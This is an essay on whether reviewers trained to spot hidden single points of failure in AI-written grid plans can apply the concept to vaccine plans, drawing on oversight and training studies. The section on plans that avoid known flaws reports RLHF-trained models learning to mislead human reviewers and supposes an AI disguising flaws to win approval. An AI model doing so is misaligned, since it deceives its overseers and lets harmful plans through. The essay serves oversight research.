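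The reviewer could fail to recognise that the concept applies. On a grid diagram, a single point of failure often appears as a place where lines meet. In the vaccine plan, it is a sentence in an appendix, while the main text describes three separate depots. The reviewer could also forget the concept and, after three months, remember only something like "check the control computers".

A reviewer who gets that far still has to apply the concept. The release service is a serious flaw only if clinics have no other way to release doses. If pharmacists are allowed to check paper records during an outage, a failure would only delay releases. The reviewer can't learn which is true from the grid course, because the answer depends on the rules for handling vaccines.

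The choice of examples also matters. If the shared component in all 20 grid plans was a piece of equipment, the reviewer could reasonably have learned to look for shared equipment and might overlook a service that an outside company runs.

### Reasons to expect some transfer

This task requires people to learn concepts from a machine and apply them to a new subject, and people have done each part separately. Four chess grandmasters did better on new puzzles after studying AlphaZero's moves, and ordinary players passed a machine's strategy from one group to the next. Statistics students have carried a familiar concept to another subject, using regression to the mean to explain baseball results over the phone.

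Some of these gains last. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* describes a lesson that taught high school students to avoid causal illusions, or seeing a cause where there is none. Six months later, the lesson still had an effect on a task with different content and set-up. Bishop and colleagues also ran an earlier version of their critical-thinking study, with 147 students in the course and 248 in other classes. They found improvements on the same four rules, and these were still present on new questions 19 weeks after the course.

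The rules that carried over in these studies were ideas that people already half knew. The hidden single point of failure is another such idea, which people half know from the advice not to put all their eggs in one basket.

The best reply is that this resemblance makes the vaccine case much easier than one that needs a machine-found concept. The grandmasters could relate AlphaZero's ideas to decades of chess experience, but a reviewer may know little about the concept or the field. People's success at each half of the task separately is therefore weak evidence that they could do both at once.

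### Reasons to expect little

In every test so far with a machine-found concept, people used it on the same kind of task they had learned it on, so transfer to other kinds of task has not been tested. However, the racing-team case shows that training can affect a decision in a new subject even when nobody mentions the training.

More worryingly, people often miss flaws even in a field they know. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who knew at least basic Python worked with an AI agent that wrote short functions for them. Some functions contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. The researchers had told everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code, yet participants fixed only 28 of the 71 undetected defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, so some defects were much harder to find than others.

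*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that people missed small but important errors when they checked a detailed list of an AI agent's steps. Both results suggest that a flaw in a long plan would be hard to find even if the subject stayed the same, though neither concerns transfer, since nobody had taught the participants a concept.

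A reviewer may also need a concept that nobody taught. Perhaps the worst flaw in the vaccine plan is that it pays clinics for each dose they order, so they will order more than they can use. Suppose reviewers are taught to spot hidden single points of failure, which account for 30% of flawed plans. A reviewer who catches 80% of those and 20% of all other flawed plans will catch only 38% overall (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), even though the lesson carried over very well.

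A course could address this by teaching several common flaws. It might also help reviewers ask better questions about flaws it didn't cover, much as college students asked better questions than children about protecting eagles. Both could help, but a longer list of concepts also makes it harder for reviewers to notice which one applies.

### Outcomes that arrive late or never

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes when an expert's intuition can be trusted. The environment must contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Kahneman had mostly studied errors in judgment, while Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders, and they were surprised to find that they largely agreed.

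Neonatal intensive care nurses seem to meet these conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. Experts who forecast political events many years ahead do not meet them. In a long study by Philip Tetlock, their forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, probably because such events are too complicated to predict.

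Plans probably contain some reliable cues, such as a shared component, which makes it more likely that everything will fail together. But reviewers would get poor feedback on their judgments. If the release service has a 2% chance of failing each month, it has a 78% chance (0.98¹²) of getting through its first year without a failure, so a reviewer who approved the flawed plan would probably see it succeed and feel vindicated. If the reviewer rejected the plan, they would never find out what would have happened.

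Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition. A reviewer who traces every dependency step by step relies on it less, but nobody can do that for a 60-page plan, and reviewers decide largely by intuition which dependencies look suspicious enough to trace.

Getting good feedback on a research idea can take a lot of work. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out an idea written by either a human expert or an AI system, spending an average of 103 hours per idea. The table shows how reviewers rated the ideas' effectiveness out of 10, first from the proposals and then from the results.

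| Source of the idea | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness after the work |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human expert | 4.83 | 4.78 |

Reviewers had judged the human ideas fairly accurately on average but had been much too optimistic about the AI ideas. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so newer systems may do better. The final difference between the AI and human ideas could be due to chance, although the larger drop for the AI ideas is unlikely to be. Reviewers who only read the proposals would have had no way to discover their mistake, which took over 4,000 hours of work to reveal.

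Even clear feedback may not keep people alert for long. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants sometimes got code that visibly failed its checks. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. Those 11 tasks came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

### Plans that avoid the flaws reviewers know

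AI developers often train systems on people's ratings, and a system can also draft many plans and submit the one reviewers seem most likely to approve. Either way, the plans that reach a reviewer may lack the flaws the reviewer has learned to spot.

A drop in reviewers' catch rate isn't necessarily bad, because the approved plans can still become safer. Suppose that out of 100 draft plans, 20 have a flaw that reviewers have learned about and five have one that they haven't. Reviewers catch 80% of the first kind and 10% of the second, so they let through 8.5 flawed plans on average. If the AI system discards all 20 drafts with the familiar flaw before review, the reviewers' catch rate falls from 66% to 10%, but only 4.5 flawed plans get through on average.

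The system might disguise flaws instead of removing them. If it rewrites the 20 plans so that their flaws are as hard to spot as those in the other five, reviewers will let through 22.5 flawed plans on average.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found something close to this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce output that people rate highly.) In one experiment, they rewarded a model for writing programs that passed the two simplest tests for each task. They chose this reward to imitate human reviewers, who usually wrote only a few simple tests. Ten students with programming experience then had up to ten minutes to judge each program.

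After this training, the students approved the model's programs 14 percentage points more often, but the programs were hardly any more likely to be correct. The share of incorrect programs that they approved rose from 30% to 48%, even though the students spent slightly longer on each program and wrote slightly more tests. Incorrect programs now often passed every test that the students wrote. They were also harder to read and contained fewer of the errors that the students looked for first.

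These were small models, and the students had little time. But the experiment shows that a model can learn to get past reviewers without anyone intending it, and a more capable model would probably be better at this. The cause also suggests a remedy, since the model's incorrect answers misled people far less often when Wen and colleagues rewarded it for correct answers instead.

For the vaccine plan, the course might work well at first and then lose its value. If the AI system learns that reviewers reject plans with a shared control computer, it could submit plans in which the shared component is harder to see. Developers could reduce this risk by keeping reviewers' verdicts out of training, and organisations could retest reviewers on recent plans.

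### Confidence that outruns accuracy

Our reviewer might have found 18 of the 20 flaws in the grid course's final test and feel just as sure when judging the vaccine plan. Kahneman and Klein call skill that varies from task to task "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule among professionals. For example, an auditor may be very good at checking unpaid bills and much worse at spotting fraud. People find it hard to tell where their own skill ends, so expertise in one task can make them overconfident about another.

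Dissanayake and colleagues found that when people missed a silent defect, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed a defect and 3.5 when they missed it. They also spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded. An organisation might therefore learn more from asking reviewers what they checked than from asking how sure they are.

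There is less evidence that training itself raises confidence more than accuracy. Guo, Jia and colleagues tested training in spotting AI-generated faces with 524 people in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026). Both accuracy and confidence improved, and the gains were still there five months later. Students who had trained before the racing-team case were less confident in their decision than the other students.

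Feedback seems to matter more than prior training. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and asked which one a person had written. Half were told the right answer after each pair, and they got 65% right, compared with 55% for the rest. The two groups were equally confident on average. People with feedback did well when they felt certain, but those without it did worst when they felt most certain, getting less than half right.

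The vaccine reviewer would have had plenty of feedback on grids but none on vaccines. Their confidence from the course could therefore be justified for the next grid plan and still be little evidence that they can judge a vaccine plan.

### What weaker transfer costs

Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 plans, of which 50 are flawed, and the reviewer mistakenly rejects 10% of the 950 sound ones. The share of approved plans that are flawed is then

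flawed share = 50 × (1 − catch rate) / (50 × (1 − catch rate) + 855)

because the reviewer approves 855 sound plans whatever happens to the flawed ones.

| Flaws caught | Flawed plans approved | Flawed share of approved plans | Flawed share of rejected plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 1.2% | 30% |
| 40% | 30 | 3.4% | 17% |
| 10% | 45 | 5.0% | 5% |
| No review | 50 | 5.0% | None rejected |

If a reviewer catches 80% of flawed plans when the plans are familiar but only 40% when they are unfamiliar, three times as many flawed plans get through. A reviewer who catches only 10% of flawed plans is no better than one who rejects a tenth of all plans at random.

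Weaker transfer also means that the reviewer rejects more sound plans for each flawed one it catches. It wrongly rejects 95 sound plans whatever the catch rate, which is about 2.4 for each flawed plan caught at a rate of 80% and about 4.8 at 40%. Even at 40%, review is worthwhile if approving a flawed plan does at least five times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. That is probably true of a plan for a national vaccine supply, but not of a plan to rearrange an office.

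An organisation could easily miss the change. The reviewer would reject 135 plans at the higher catch rate and 115 at the lower one, a difference that could look like ordinary variation between batches.

### The missing experiment

An experiment could test this directly with people who review plans for a living. Half would study 20 grid plans and learn to spot hidden single points of failure. The other half, an active control group, would study 20 grid plans of the same length, with the same amount of feedback, but learn to spot schedules that leave no time for delays.

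Both groups would later review plans with both kinds of flaw. If each group did better only on the flaw it had studied, people would have transferred a concept. If the training had only made them more suspicious, both groups would object more to everything.

The test plans would come from fields that vary in how closely they relate to the course. Each flawed plan would have a similar counterpart in which the shared component does no serious harm.

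| Field | Flawed plan | Nearby negative |
|---|---|---|
| Power grids (near) | One computer controls both supply lines | One computer displays data from both lines but controls neither |
| City water | Two pumping stations share one power line | They share a line, but each has its own generator |
| Vaccine supply | One service must release every batch | Pharmacists can release batches when the service is down |
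| Payment controls (far) | Three managers approve payments using one clerk's figures | Each manager checks the figures against bank records |

The negatives matter because training can make people too critical. Bishop and colleagues asked students to rate a sound argument for a course of action. Sixteen months after the critical-thinking course, students who had taken it rated the argument 5.6 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for other students. A similar effect on reviewers would lead an organisation to reject good plans.

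Nobody should tell the reviewers that the course is relevant or that the plans are a test. Korteling and colleagues set the same condition for studies of transfer. The plans could arrive three months after the course as ordinary paid work from another organisation, with an explanation afterwards. The reviewers would need to see the plans least like the course material first, because a grid plan would remind them of the course.

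The researchers would also need to know which plans were flawed. They could take plans written by an AI system and add the flaws themselves. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes a study that did this with plans for writing tasks, for example by leaving out a step. (Cognitive forcing functions are prompts that make people think before they accept an AI's output.) Specialists in each field would then have to confirm that the altered plans were flawed and the others sound.

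The share of flawed plans is harder to make realistic. If 5% of plans were flawed, each reviewer would have to read 200 plans to see ten flawed ones. The experiment would have to use a higher share, which could make reviewers more alert than they would be in practice.

The average effect of training against biases is a reasonable guide to how many people the experiment needs. Swaryandini and colleagues estimated it at 0.26 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* with the usual 5% threshold for significance,

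people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

With *d* at 0.26, each group needs 15.7 / 0.0676, or about 232 people. Researchers have to estimate the spread of scores from the data, and correcting for this raises the number slightly, to about 235 per group, or 470 altogether. The estimate of 0.26 is uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from 0.14, which would require about 800 people per group, to 0.39, which would require just over 100.

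All of these people have to take the delayed test, but fewer than a quarter of the students in Bishop and colleagues' study took theirs. At that rate, the researchers would have to start with almost 1,000 people per group, so they should pay people well to return.

An effect this small would make little practical difference. Suppose untrained reviewers catch 40% of flaws on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across reviewers. An improvement of 0.26 standard deviations would raise the average to about 45%. In the example with 1,000 plans, the flawed share of approved plans would fall from 3.4% to 3.1%. A smaller experiment that found no effect could still rule out the much larger improvement that would make such a course clearly worthwhile.

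A familiar concept like this one is a sensible starting point. If reviewers can't transfer it from grids to vaccines, they are unlikely to do better with a concept that only a machine has used. If they can, researchers could teach a machine-found concept the same way in a second experiment.

### Alternatives that need less transfer

A checklist would prompt the vaccine reviewer to check whether any single component could stop all three depots, but the reviewer would still have to find the release service and judge how much it matters. A checklist is also the easiest kind of review for an AI system to anticipate.

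Software could do much of the checking for this particular flaw by removing each component of the plan in turn and testing whether vaccines could still reach the clinics. This would work only if someone had listed every dependency, including the one in the appendix.

In the premortem that Kahneman and Klein recommend, a team imagines that its plan has failed. Each member spends two minutes writing down reasons for the failure, and then everyone reads theirs out, starting with the leader. People tend to think of more criticisms when they treat the failure as certain, and the exercise makes it easier to voice doubts. A premortem on the vaccine plan would prompt people to look for whatever could stop the supply, but someone would still have to think of the release service.

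Another option is to train reviewers directly on vaccine plans. Guo and colleagues found that training aimed at one image generator tended to produce larger gains than general training. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round of tasks and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. The study had no comparison group, so some of that gain may have come from getting used to the tasks. This training needs vaccine plans with known flaws, which may be scarce. Simulated failures could supply some, and would give reviewers the rapid feedback that real plans don't.

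Specialists need the least transfer, because they already know the field. Advanced programmers in the same study fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The study had only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but the pattern suggests that a vaccine logistics expert would judge a vaccine logistics plan better than someone who is merely used to working with AI. Even so, the advanced programmers failed to fix over 40% of the defects. A specialist may also be unable to judge a plan that combines several fields or relies on a concept no specialist has learned.

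An organisation could also use both kinds of reviewer. Suppose a specialist catches 60% of flaws, a reviewer from the grid course catches 40%, and each wrongly rejects 10% of sound plans. If their errors are independent and either can block a plan, together they catch 76% of flaws (1 − 0.4 × 0.6), and only 1.5% of approved plans are flawed. They also reject about 180 of 950 sound plans, nearly twice as many as one reviewer would. In practice their errors would overlap, because a flaw that is hard for one to spot is probably hard for the other.
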